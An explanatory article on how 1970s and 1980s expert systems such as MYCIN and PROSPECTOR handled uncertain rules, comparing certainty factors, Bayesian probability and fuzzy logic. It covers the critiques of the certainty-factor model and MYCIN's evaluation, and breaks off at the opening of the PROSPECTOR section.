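# Fuzzy Logic, Certainty Factors and Probability in the Expert Systems of the 1970s and 1980s

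## Expert systems and the problem of uncertain rules

An expert system is a computer program that imitates a specialist's judgement by applying if-then rules to the facts of a case. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers, and soon companies, built expert systems for medicine, geology, chemistry and industrial control. The rules came from human experts, who often held them with reservations, since a symptom might make a disease more likely without proving it, or a rock formation might suggest ore. The builders had to express this uncertainty in numbers and choose a method for combining them, and they disagreed about the method for two decades. Some used probability theory, while the developers of the medical program MYCIN devised their own scale, the certainty factor. From 1983 Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer known for his work in mathematical systems theory, argued that much of the uncertainty in experts'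 rules came from vague words, which neither scheme could handle, and proposed his fuzzy logic as a replacement for both.

### Rules, facts and chains of inference

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began developing in the early 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book on the project, divides an expert system into a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, the general program that applies them. This separation lets a programmer change the medical rules without changing the inference engine.

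One MYCIN rule runs roughly as follows. If the identity of the organism causing the infection is not yet certain, and the organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped, and grows in the presence of oxygen, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The "if" part is the premise. When the facts of a case satisfy the premise, the program records the conclusion, which can then serve as a premise for another rule.

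Rules can form chains. Given "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", a program can start from the fact A and work forward to C. It can also start from the goal, C, and look for rules that would establish it. The second rule establishes C if B is true, and the first establishes B if A is true, so the program asks its user about A. MYCIN mostly used this method, called backward chaining.

Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* traces how a whole consultation developed from one goal rule. The rule's premise was that the patient had an organism requiring treatment. Another rule made treatment necessary for any organism associated with significant disease, so the program next had to determine whether the patient's organism was significant. One of its several rules for this counted an organism as probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule drew any conclusion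 about where a sample came from, so the program prompted the doctor for this information.

The order of questions therefore depended on the patient rather than on a fixed tree, and anyone could add a rule without stating how it related to the others. The rule base grew from 200 rules in the original system to almost 500 by 1978. The doctors on the project liked this arrangement because they could follow and correct the reasoning in a chain of rules.

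### Why the rules came with doubts

DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program, worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory data using rules that had no degrees of certainty. Its builders had arranged the rules so that the program never had evidence both for and against the same conclusion. MYCIN's builders expected to do something similar but could not. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, recall that Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, the two physicians who supplied the first rules, used phrases such as "suggests" or "lends credence to" when they described what observations meant.

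There were good reasons for that way of talking. A laboratory usually needed a day or two, sometimes longer, to identify an organism, and a gravely ill patient could not wait that long for a drug. Bacteria in a blood sample might have come from the skin or the laboratory. Szolovits, in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics*, calls uncertainty the central fact about medical reasoning and finds it at every stage, from patients who cannot say exactly how they feel to pharmacologists who do not fully understand why a drug works.

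One uncertain rule is easy to handle on its own. It is harder when an uncertain conclusion becomes the premise of another rule, or when four rules support a hypothesis and a fifth counts against it. The program then has to carry uncertainty along a chain of rules and combine the results of separate rules. MYCIN's team began by attaching weights between 0 and 1 to its rules and looked to probability theory for a way to combine them.

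### Probability, odds and independence

A probability is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Some statisticians reserve it for events that repeat, such as coin tosses. Others, called subjectivists or Bayesians, use it to express a person's degree of belief, given what that person knows. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, point out that only a subjectivist can put a probability on a one-off event such as the discovery of a room-temperature superconductor before 2000. Expert systems needed the subjectivist reading because nobody had frequency data for many of their rules.

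A conditional probability is the probability of one statement given that another is true. Take 100 patients with an infection of the blood, and suppose that in 20 of them the culprit is a gut bacterium called bacteroides. (The figures are invented.) Before any examination the probability of bacteroides is 0.2, the prior probability. Suppose next that the infection entered through the gut in 12 of those 20 patients, and in 8 of the other 80. A doctor who learns that a patient's infection came through the gut can forget everyone except these 20 people, and 12 of them have bacteroides. The probability has risen to 0.6, the posterior probability. Bayes' theorem gives the same result as a formula, where H is the hypothesis and E the evidence:

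P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Here that is 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 0.2, or 0.6. The theorem uses the probability that a patient with the disease has the finding to calculate the probability that a patient with the finding has the disease.

Odds express the same belief as the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In this form Bayes' theorem becomes a single multiplication of the odds by the likelihood ratio. Entry through the gut is six times as probable with bacteroides (12 in 20) as without it (8 in 80), so the likelihood ratio is six. Six times 0.25 gives odds of 1.5, which is a probability of 0.6 again. PROSPECTOR, an expert system that helped geologists look for mineral deposits, worked with odds.

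Suppose a second finding has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the two findings are conditionally independent, we can multiply again, which gives odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, or a probability of about 0.82. Conditional independence here means that once we know whether the patient has bacteroides, learning one finding doesn't change the probability of the other. But if the second finding is only the first one reported by another nurse, the probability is still 0.6, because multiplying would count the same evidence twice.

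Two symptoms can be independent among people with a disease, and among people without it, yet still be correlated in the population as a whole. Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, uses the example of vomiting and diarrhoea, which occur together far more often than they would by chance. Suppose that one person in 100 has a stomach infection, that half the infected have each symptom, and that one in 100 of everyone else has each. Even if the symptoms are independent within each group, they occur together about twelve times as often as they would if they were independent in the whole population, because the infection causes both.

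### The numbers that nobody had

Without assumptions of independence, the number of probabilities needed grows exponentially with the number of findings. Three yes-or-no findings can occur in eight combinations, and the joint distribution assigns a probability to each. Because the eight probabilities must add up to 1, specifying seven determines the eighth. In general, n findings require 2ⁿ − 1 probabilities, which is about a thousand for ten findings and about a million for twenty.

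Henrion and colleagues calculate how many probabilities diagnosis requires. If a patient may have any combination of n diseases, there are 2ⁿ − 1 priors to specify, plus 2ⁿ(2ᵐ − 1) probabilities for m findings given each combination. Early Bayesian programs reduced this total to m × n conditional probabilities and n − 1 priors by assuming that every patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that findings are conditionally independent given the disease.

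| Diseases | Findings | Numbers needed in full | Numbers under the two assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 31 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 32,767 | 54 |
| 10 | 50 | about 10¹⁸ | 509 |

Critics nicknamed the simplified method "Idiot's Bayes", but it performed rather well. A program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, built by the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues in the early 1970s, averaged over 90 per cent correct diagnoses, compared with 65 to 80 per cent for expert physicians. Yet Henrion and colleagues date the loss of enthusiasm for the method to the same years. They blame clumsy interfaces, poor fit with doctors' working habits, and the most common complaint, that the assumptions were too crude for medicine.

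Even the few numbers required were hard to obtain. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, a critique of MYCIN's method, names the lack of adequate data as the main practical limit on Bayes' theorem. Where data were missing, someone had to ask the experts, and Charniak concedes that doctors know the prior probability of a disease only to within a few orders of magnitude. Rough priors are still much better than none, because leaving them out, as several programs did, amounts to treating all diseases as equally common. Mononucleosis and Hodgkin's disease can look alike in a lymph node biopsy, and a doctor who forgot that the first is fairly common and the second rare would diagnose badly.

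According to Buchanan and Shortliffe, some members of the MYCIN team preferred a scheme with one number per rule to a theoretically sounder one that would have required experts to estimate two or more. The preference was reasonable, since the team had to get several hundred rules from busy physicians.

The objection about independence is weaker than it looked at the time. Charniak set out to explain the limitations of Bayesian statistics and found, to his dismay, that they were less serious than he had thought. Symptoms are not independent in the whole population, since vomiting and diarrhoea tend to occur together, but assuming that they are affects only the denominator of Bayes' theorem. The denominator is the same for every disease, so the ranking of diseases does not change. The assumption that symptoms are independent given the disease matters more, and it is sometimes false. A patient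 with hardened arteries who has one lung symptom will probably have another. A doctor explains this by an intermediate condition, left heart syndrome, in which blood backs up into the lungs. Charniak would add that condition to the program, which takes one extra number, and treat the lung symptoms as independent given the syndrome. Where there is no obvious intermediate condition, as with a second heart murmur, a special rule for the combination is enough.

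More generally, Charniak argues that unrestricted dependence among symptoms would defeat any scheme. If the weight of a finding changes with every other finding present, no set of separate rules can capture it, whether they use probabilities or anything else. The enormous count measures how many ways the findings might interact. A method that needs fewer numbers has assumed something about those interactions, whether or not its inventors stated the assumption.

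### Two kinds of doubt

So far the uncertainty has concerned statements with a clear meaning. A patient's blood either contains bacteroides or does not, and more evidence can remove the doctor's uncertainty about which is true. The statement "Mary is young" is vague, because "young" has no sharp boundary. Even if we know Mary's exact age, say 34, we may hesitate to call her young, and no further fact about her will settle the question.

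Builders of expert systems often treated uncertainty and vagueness as one problem. One of MYCIN's questions was whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate". Buchanan and Shortliffe list such imprecise language as "another source of uncertainty", and they accepted "Yes (0.7)" as a doctor's answer. This could mean either that the dose probably met some definite standard, which the doctor could not check, or that the doctor knew the exact dose and thought it fairly adequate. Buchanan and Shortliffe knew of fuzzy logic, which would have graded the meaning of "adequate" separately, but rejected it as a layer of detail that their information did not justify.

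*From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems* (Gaines and Shaw, 1985), a sympathetic history of Zadeh's ideas, makes the opposite mistake by treating strength of evidence as a degree of truth. It quotes a MYCIN rule that concludes, with a strength of 0.7, that an organism is bacteroides. It correctly observes that the rule offers evidence for this conclusion and does not assert it as true, but then calls the 0.7 a "truth value". The number measures only how strongly the evidence supports the identification, not the degree to which the organism is bacteroides.

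The two kinds of doubt may need different arithmetic. When a rule's premise joined several conditions with "and", MYCIN gave the premise the lowest of their values. In Shortliffe's example, MYCIN assigns 1.0 to an organism being gram-negative, 0.8 to its being rod-shaped and 0.6 to its using oxygen, so the whole premise receives 0.6. Such a scheme is truth-functional, meaning that the degree of "A and B" or "A or B" depends only on the degrees of A and B. Fuzzy logic is also truth-functional.

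Probability is not truth-functional, because the probabilities of two statements do not determine the probability of their conjunction. In one toss of a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" each have probability 0.5, and "heads and tails" has probability 0. In two tosses, "heads on the first" and "heads on the second" also have probability 0.5 each, but their conjunction has probability 0.25. Calculating the probability of a conjunction therefore requires knowing how the statements are related. A truth-functional scheme does not need that information, so it avoids the 2ⁿ numbers in a full joint distribution over n statements. Gaines and Shaw see another advantage, because they think a program can explain its conclusions step by step only if its logic is truth-functional.

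### The order of events

Zadeh's "Fuzzy Sets" (1965) described sets to which things belong by degrees. In 1974 Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian used the idea to control a small steam engine with verbal rules. MYCIN's builders, who according to Gaines and Shaw did not at first know of fuzzy sets, applied for their first grant in October 1973 and published their model of inexact reasoning in 1975. Richard Duda, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson published the Bayesian method behind PROSPECTOR in 1976. Zadeh published a paper proposing fuzzy logic for expert systems in 1983. In 1985 the advocates of probability, whose methods most AI researchers then thought impractical, helped to found a workshop on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. In the late 1980s belief networks, graphs that record which variables depend directly on which, let them state independence case by case. Spiegelhalter, Dawid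 and colleagues (1993) wrote that probability theory had "made a comeback", which they credited to the use of conditional independence.

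## MYCIN's certainty factors

Edward Shortliffe, who designed MYCIN for his doctoral thesis, and the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan published the program's method for handling uncertainty in a 1975 paper, *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*. Two professors on Shortliffe's thesis committee had encouraged them to give the weights on the rules a formal basis. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they then spent many months reading, much of it in confirmation theory, the part of the philosophy of science that deals with how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

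Support is different from probability, because a finding can strongly support a rare disease and still leave it improbable. The 1975 paper describes an expert who agreed that three observations supported streptococcus to degree 0.7, but not that they supported "not streptococcus" to degree 0.3. This would be a mistake if the 0.7 were a probability, because the two numbers would have to add up to 1. It makes sense if the 0.7 measures support, since evidence for streptococcus is not also weak evidence against it. Shortliffe and Buchanan designed the certainty factor (CF) to measure support. It runs from -1, when the evidence disproves the hypothesis, through 0, when the evidence has no bearing on it, to 1, when the evidence proves it.

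### Belief and disbelief

The 1975 definition has two parts, a measure of belief (MB) for evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis and a measure of disbelief (MD) for evidence that lowers it:

MB = (P(H given E) − P(H)) ÷ (1 − P(H))

MD = (P(H) − P(H given E)) ÷ P(H)

When evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis, the measure of disbelief (MD) is 0, and when it lowers the probability, the measure of belief (MB) is 0. The certainty factor is MB − MD.

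In the invented example of blood infections, learning that the infection came through the gut raised the probability of bacteroides from 0.2 to 0.6. This increase of 0.4 is half the 0.8 that separated the original probability from certainty, so MB and CF are both 0.5. A finding that lowered the probability from 0.2 to 0.1 would remove half of the existing belief, giving an MD of 0.5 and a CF of -0.5. The formulas are also consistent with the expert's point about streptococcus, because evidence that gives a hypothesis a CF of 0.5 gives its negation a CF of -0.5.

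The team did not have the probabilities to calculate most of MYCIN's CFs this way. Some came from published studies of how common diseases are, such as those in a rule linking the cause of meningitis to the patient's age. For most rules a doctor supplied one number, and the definition explained its intended meaning. Prior probabilities then seemed to play no part. Shortliffe and Buchanan defended this by pointing out that when many hypotheses compete, each has a small prior, so the CF almost equals the posterior probability. (A rise from 0.01 to 0.6 gives a CF of 0.596.) This reasonably describes MYCIN's main question, which organism is causing the infection. It fails for the program's yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5.

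### The combining rules

When a premise in a MYCIN rule joins conditions with "and", its certainty factor (CF) is the lowest of the conditions' CFs. When it joins them with "or", its CF is the highest. Zadeh had defined the same two operations for fuzzy sets.

In a chain of rules, MYCIN multiplies each rule's CF by the CF of its premise. The rule about Enterobacteriaceae has a CF of 0.8, and its premise has a CF of 0.6 in Shortliffe's example, so the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the premise has a negative CF, the rule contributes nothing.

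The fourth situation is the commonest topic of later argument. Two rules support the same hypothesis, with CFs x and y. MYCIN combines them as

x + y(1 − x)

When two rules support the same conclusion, the first raises belief part of the way to certainty, and the second closes a fraction of the remaining gap equal to its own CF. With CFs of 0.4 and 0.6, the result is 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.76. Starting with the 0.6 gives the same answer.

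Suppose a third rule counts against the hypothesis, with a CF of −0.5. The original scheme kept one running total for belief and another for disbelief, and subtracted at the end: 0.76 − 0.5 = 0.26. MYCIN needed both totals because with a single running balance, the result would have depended on the order of the rules. Taking 0.4 first, then −0.5, then 0.6 would have given 0.5.

### Van Melle's revision

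Subtracting disbelief from belief produced some strange conclusions. Suppose eight or nine rules with CFs between 0.4 and 0.8 support a hypothesis, bringing belief to about 0.999. One contrary rule with a CF of 0.8 then reduces the result to 0.199. A single rule can cancel most of the support from many others because total belief can never exceed 1, however much evidence there is. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, this occasionally led MYCIN to wrong inferences.

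William van Melle, a member of the project, changed the rule for evidence of opposite signs. The program still adds the two CFs, but then divides by 1 minus the smaller of their sizes, ignoring the minus sign:

(x + y) ÷ (1 − min(|x|, |y|))

The worked case now gives 0.26 ÷ 0.5 = 0.52, and the lopsided one gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or more than 0.99. The order in which the factors are combined no longer matters, even with a single running total. Combining 0.4 and -0.5 first gives -0.1 ÷ 0.6, about -0.17, and adding 0.6 to that gives 0.43 ÷ 0.83, which is 0.52 again. The program could therefore store one number per hypothesis instead of two, which was van Melle's other reason for the change. From about 1977 the revised rule was standard in every system built with EMYCIN, the general program left after the team removed MYCIN's medical rules.

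Other defects remained. The combined CF rises quickly as supporting evidence is added, so ten rules with a CF of only 0.3 each reach 0.97 together. The team also split "if A or B or C, then D" into three separate rules, which is harmless when the conclusions are certain. But if each rule has a CF of 0.6 and all three conditions hold, the separate rules give 0.94, while the single rule would give 0.6. The builders knew about this but said they left it alone because a clear need to fix it never arose.

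### The 0.2 cutoff and the meaning of 0.05

MYCIN treated a condition as unknown unless its CF was above 0.2. This cutoff saved effort but had no basis in the 1975 model. Without it, a faint suspicion would satisfy the first condition of a rule, and the program would go on to investigate the other conditions, perhaps asking the doctor several more questions. Yet the rule could contribute almost nothing, because a premise takes the lowest of its CFs. The cutoff also meant that the difference between 0.19 and 0.21 decided whether the program went on reasoning. In van Melle's example, the hypothesis with nine supporting rules ended just below 0.2.

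In February 1976 the team argued about this by e-mail. Victor Yu, a doctor, was writing the rules for meningitis and had given many of them CFs of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. Each of these rules recorded a clinical hint that meant little alone, but several together could raise a diagnosis above the cutoff. Four rules at 0.05 give a total of 0.19, and a fifth raises it to 0.23. Carli Scott, who summarised the dispute for the group, thought such fine steps were nothing new, since older rules already had CFs of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35.

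William Clancey, then a student on the project, replied that the older steps hardly mattered. Above 0.2, changing a CF by as much as 0.2 did not affect which rules succeeded. Below 0.2, a tiny change could affect this, but nobody on the team could say with confidence how a rule at 0.05 would affect the program differently from a rule at 0.1. Clancey also could not see how something could be evidence yet too weak to count as known.

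Yu's procedure, as Scott described it, gives a partial answer. Yu adjusted the numbers until they worked with the cutoff and the combining rule, then fixed the scale and stopped adjusting. If the program later went wrong, Yu looked for missing medical information to add. On this account, 0.05 meant roughly a fifth of the weight needed to make an organism worth considering. This meaning is usable but depends on one program's cutoff and arithmetic. Buchanan also worried that Yu would come to rely on a combining rule that the team hoped to replace.

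Jan Aikins, another member, doubted that CFs should have exact meanings, arguing that doctors on the East Coast would then disagree with them and refuse to use the program. Yu answered that human lives were at stake, and that if other doctors had data against a rule, the team should hear about it. In reply to the suggestion that the time would be better spent adding medical knowledge, Yu referred Aikins to the parable of the house built on sand (Matthew 7:24–27).

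The argument led Clancey to write a memo with an example about carrying an umbrella. A forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain supports rain with a CF of 0.1, and so does a cloudy sky. Summer counts against rain with a CF of -0.9. Each number looks reasonable alone. When all three conditions hold, MYCIN's original rule gives 0.19 − 0.9 = -0.71, a firm prediction of a dry day. Clancey's own judgement was 0.5 in favour of rain, because clouds and a forecast of rain are much stronger evidence in a season that normally has neither. Van Melle's revision makes the error worse, giving -0.88. Clancey concluded that the rules can be combined only if their premises do not interact, and noted with some embarrassment that Shortliffe's thesis had already said so.

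### What Adams derived from probability

Shortliffe and Buchanan had presented their scheme as an alternative to probability theory, but Adams showed in 1976 that a large part of it was probability theory with an assumption of independence. By the definition of MB, evidence multiplies the probability that the hypothesis is false by 1 − MB. A finding with an MB of 0.4 therefore reduces that probability to 0.6 of its previous value, and one with an MB of 0.6 reduces it to 0.4. If the two findings are independent, both in the whole population and among people without the disease, together they reduce it to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 of its starting value, so the combined MB is 0.76. MYCIN's rule for combining supporting evidence gives the same result, and so it follows from probability theory under these assumptions. The rule for accumulating disbelief follows in the same way, with independence among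 people who have the disease replacing independence among those who do not.

Independence in the whole population is a strong assumption. Two symptoms of one disease normally occur together more often than chance predicts, as Charniak's example of vomiting and diarrhoea showed. Adams worked out how tightly the assumption limits the MBs. Suppose a disease has a prior of 1 in 11, and one finding has an MB of 0.7, which raises the probability to 8 in 11, eight times the prior. Because the probability cannot exceed 1, a second finding that is independent of the first, both in the population and among people with the disease, can raise it by a factor of at most 11/8, so its MB must be below 0.04. A doctor who gave the second finding an MB of 0.3 would have contradicted the assumptions behind the arithmetic, and MYCIN would not have detected the contradiction.

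The certainty factor can also rank hypotheses wrongly. Adams imagined two diseases with priors of 0.8 and 0.2, and evidence that raises them to 0.9 and 0.8. The first disease is still more probable, but its CF is 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5, while the CF of the second is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. A program that ranks diseases by CF will put the less probable one first, because the CF measures the rise in each disease's probability rather than its final value. The problem disappears if all the priors are equal, but the diseases a doctor has to choose between are seldom equally common.

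Adams also objected that the rules for "and" and "or" depend on unstated assumptions about how the hypotheses are related. For example, two mutually exclusive diseases cannot both be present, whatever their CFs. Adams further held that no natural set of assumptions would justify MYCIN's multiplication along a chain, but this goes too far. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients have a finding, 20 of those 50 have an intermediate condition, 10 of those 20 have the disease, and no other patients have the condition or the disease. The finding raises the probability of the condition from 0.2 to 0.4, a CF of 0.25. The condition raises the probability of the disease from 0.1 to 0.5, a CF of 0.44. The product of these CFs is 0.11. The direct calculation gives the same result, since the finding raises the probability of the disease from 0.1 to 0.2, a CF of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11.

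MYCIN's calculation agrees exactly with probability theory whenever a single supporting finding bears on the disease only through the intermediate condition. The agreement fails when the evidence about the condition is mixed, because the difference MB − MD then does not correspond to any change in probability. It also fails when the evidence counts against the condition, because MYCIN then passes none of that evidence on to the disease.

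### Heckerman's likelihood ratios

The definition and the combining rules also conflict with each other, as Heckerman (1985) showed in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*. Suppose a patient has a disease with probability 0.4, and two findings have CFs of 0.7 and -0.5. Under the 1975 definition, if the supporting finding comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41. If the contrary finding comes first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. The order matters because the definition scales favourable evidence by the probability's distance from 1 and unfavourable evidence by its distance from 0. MYCIN's combining rules give the same answer in either order, so they cannot be consistent with the definition.

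Since one of the two had to go, Heckerman gave up the definition. The paper keeps the properties that Shortliffe and Buchanan had wanted the numbers to have: the order of the evidence should not matter, a CF of 0 should change nothing, and a CF should mean the same whatever else we already know. It also requires equal and opposite CFs to cancel, which in the original work had been only a consequence of the combining rule. Heckerman then asked which probabilistic quantities behave like this, and proved that all of them are transformations of the likelihood ratio. There are infinitely many such transformations, and one of them reproduces MYCIN's revised rule exactly. Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, a later survey, gives it in a simple form, where λ is the likelihood ratio:

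CF = (λ − 1) ÷ λ when λ is 1 or more

CF = λ − 1 when λ is less than 1

We can check this with the worked case. Bayes' theorem multiplies the likelihood ratios, and the CFs follow.

| Evidence | CF | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First supporting rule | 0.4 | 1.67 |
| Second supporting rule | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Both together | 0.76 | 4.17 |
| Contrary rule | -0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.52 | 2.08 |

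The last line is van Melle's 0.52. The original rule's 0.26 would correspond to a likelihood ratio of only 1.35. Van Melle wanted to stop one contrary rule from overwhelming nine others, and his formula turned out to be a form of Bayes' theorem. The nine rules should outweigh the contrary one because their combined likelihood ratio is about 1,000, and a contrary ratio of 0.2 reduces it only to about 200.

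The new reading changes the number an expert should give. In the bacteroides example, entry through the gut has a likelihood ratio of 6, so its CF is 5/6, or 0.83, whereas the 1975 definition gave 0.5. A doctor who reported the probability of bacteroides given the finding would say 0.6. An expert asked how strongly the finding points to bacteroides could honestly give any of the three, but a rule base that mixes them has no consistent meaning.

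MYCIN's certainty factors probably mixed changes in belief with absolute probabilities. The team had asked experts questions such as "How strongly does E confirm H?", and Heckerman reports that their answers corresponded roughly to the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that a CF of 0.2 could mean either a precise small increase in probability or a doctor's doubt about the rule itself. Some CFs also reflected how harmful a mistake would be. One rule had MYCIN consider *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns but omitted other bacteria that can infect burns, because *Pseudomonas* often kills and resists most common antibiotics. Heckerman suggested a cleaner method, in which experts either estimate the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio or assume the hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 and estimate what it would be given the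 evidence.

Requiring a CF to mean the same whatever else we know amounts to assuming that the evidence is conditionally independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This is Clancey's point about the umbrella, stated in probabilities. The assumption is weaker than the independence in the whole population that Adams needed, but stronger than the assumption in "Idiot's Bayes", which requires independence only within each disease.

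With three or more candidates, findings that are independent given each organism can be dependent given "not A". Suppose the culprit is one of three organisms, A, B or C, so "not A" means B or C. If the first finding rules out C, "not A" means B alone, and the probability of the second finding given "not A" changes from a mixture of the values for B and C to the value for B. MYCIN had to choose among many organisms, so its central decision violated the independence condition that its arithmetic required.

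The paper's other requirement is that the network of rules be a tree, so that each finding reaches a hypothesis by only one route. Otherwise, the program may count a finding twice. MYCIN's network was not a tree, so its builders added special procedures to cope with this. In the abstract of *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (1985) states that the model's assumptions are rarely true in practice. Certainty factors cannot represent some dependencies at all, such as those between two possible causes of one effect.

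Under the new reading, MYCIN's multiplication along chains of rules becomes an approximation, and sometimes a poor one, because each rule covers only the case where its premise is true. Heckerman gives the example of a person who likes solo backpacking trips, which counts against being an extrovert with a CF of -0.5. Extroverts are more likely to do social work (0.4). If people who are not extroverts are correspondingly less likely to do it (-0.4), then the backpacking should lower our belief that this person does social work, with a CF of -0.2 on Heckerman's scale, but MYCIN computes 0. No single reading of the numbers makes all of MYCIN's rules for combining them exact. The 1975 definition suits chains but fails when evidence conflicts, while the likelihood ratio handles conflicting evidence but only approximates chains.

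### Short chains and rounded numbers

In January 1976, before Adams's paper appeared, Shortliffe made several of the same criticisms in a long internal memo, written with help from a medical student, Dana Ludwig. The memo described five alternative models and recommended seriously considering one that used prior probabilities. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but largely because MYCIN was already giving good advice.

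They could also explain why the flaws did little harm. MYCIN's chains of inference were short, and premises often had a CF of 1.0, so multiplying along the chain changed little. Most conclusions came from a single rule, so the program seldom had to combine rules except on a few key questions. It also listed the leading organisms and chose drugs to cover them all, so it did not have to name one best diagnosis, and a mistake in the order of the list was less serious. Adams agreed that the short chains probably explained how MYCIN had escaped the difficulties.

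In 1979 Clancey and Gregory Cooper tested how much the precision of the CFs mattered. They ran ten meningitis cases repeatedly, each time rounding the CFs in all the rules to a coarser scale. With five intervals, for example, the only values available were 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They then compared the list of organisms and the recommended drugs with the originals. The cases in the last row of the table are also in the row above it.

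| Cases (out of 10) | 10 intervals | 5 intervals | 4 intervals | 3 intervals | 2 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same organisms and therapy | 9 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Different organisms | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Different organisms and therapy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Rounding the rules' CFs to a scale of five intervals changed the therapy in none of the ten cases. Even with two intervals, where a CF could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, the therapy changed in just three cases, although the list of organisms changed in nine. Yu had insisted in 1976 that the meningitis rules were sensitive to their CFs. Rounding to steps of 0.2 turns a CF of 0.05 into 0 and one of 0.15 into 0.2, so the rules would have lost any such fine gradations they still had, without any change in the drugs each patient received.

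The results partly reflect medicine, since one antibiotic kills many kinds of bacteria and the list of bacteria can change without affecting the prescription. They also partly reflect the rules, whose CFs clustered at 0.8 and 0.2. Scales of ten and five intervals leave both values unchanged, but with two intervals 0.8 rounds to 1 and 0.2 to 0, and the lists changed greatly. The experiment altered only the numbers on the rules, not the method of combining them, so it could not show whether a different method would have given different advice.

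### The blinded evaluation

The claim that MYCIN gave good advice rests on three studies. In the first, which Shortliffe ran for his thesis, five Stanford specialists reviewed its advice on 15 patients with blood infections. In the second, ten specialists, half of them from other centres, reviewed another 15 cases. MYCIN's approval rating was about 75 per cent in both, but nobody knew whether that was good. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains that the judges knew they were assessing a computer and may have been stricter with it, and that there was no figure for how often specialists approve of one another.

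The third study, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, dealt with both problems. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for all ten patients from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged the 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that a program had written some of them. They rated each as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

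| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases where a treatable organism went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
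| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, ahead of a faculty average of 55.5 per cent. In the three cases where most judges did not accept its advice, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many or most of them wanted two drugs. Its prescriptions covered every treatable organism, while several of the doctors missed one, mostly in a case of tuberculous meningitis. The doctors who had treated the patients also covered every treatable organism, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight one drug or none would have been enough.

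MYCIN led the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80, and ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The results suggest that MYCIN prescribed about as well as good specialists, which was remarkable for a program in 1979.

The study is much weaker evidence for certainty factors, because it tested the whole program. Yu and colleagues credit MYCIN's success to its detailed medical knowledge, its systematic consideration of rare diseases and its up-to-date drug recommendations. They do not mention the method of combining CFs. If the therapy in the same ten cases survived Clancey and Cooper's rounding of every CF to the nearest 0.2, its success cannot show that the arithmetic was right. A Bayesian program with the same medical rules would probably have prescribed much the same drugs. Heckerman likewise suggested, based on the sensitivity test, that the details of the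 uncertainty calculation may not have been critical to MYCIN's performance.

Adams warned that the model could not be expected to do as well in many other fields, and its builders agreed that its limitations might be serious in some of them. By then the model was already spreading. EMYCIN applied the combining rules to new subjects, and Heckerman describes the CF model as the standard approach to uncertainty in rule-based systems. Few of those systems had an evaluation comparable to MYCIN's. Shortliffe eventually joined the critics. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, sets out the model's theoretical and practical limits and recommends belief networks as a promising way to build expert systems.

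## PROSPECTOR's odds and inference network

PROSPECTOR judged how closely a region matched the conditions in which a particular kind of ore forms. Richard Duda, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson, at the research institute SRI International in California, devised its method of calculation. PROSPECTOR used prior probabilities and took two numbers from the expert for each rule, whereas MYCIN left out the priors and used one number per rule. PROSPECTOR then multiplied odds as Bayes' theorem prescribes.

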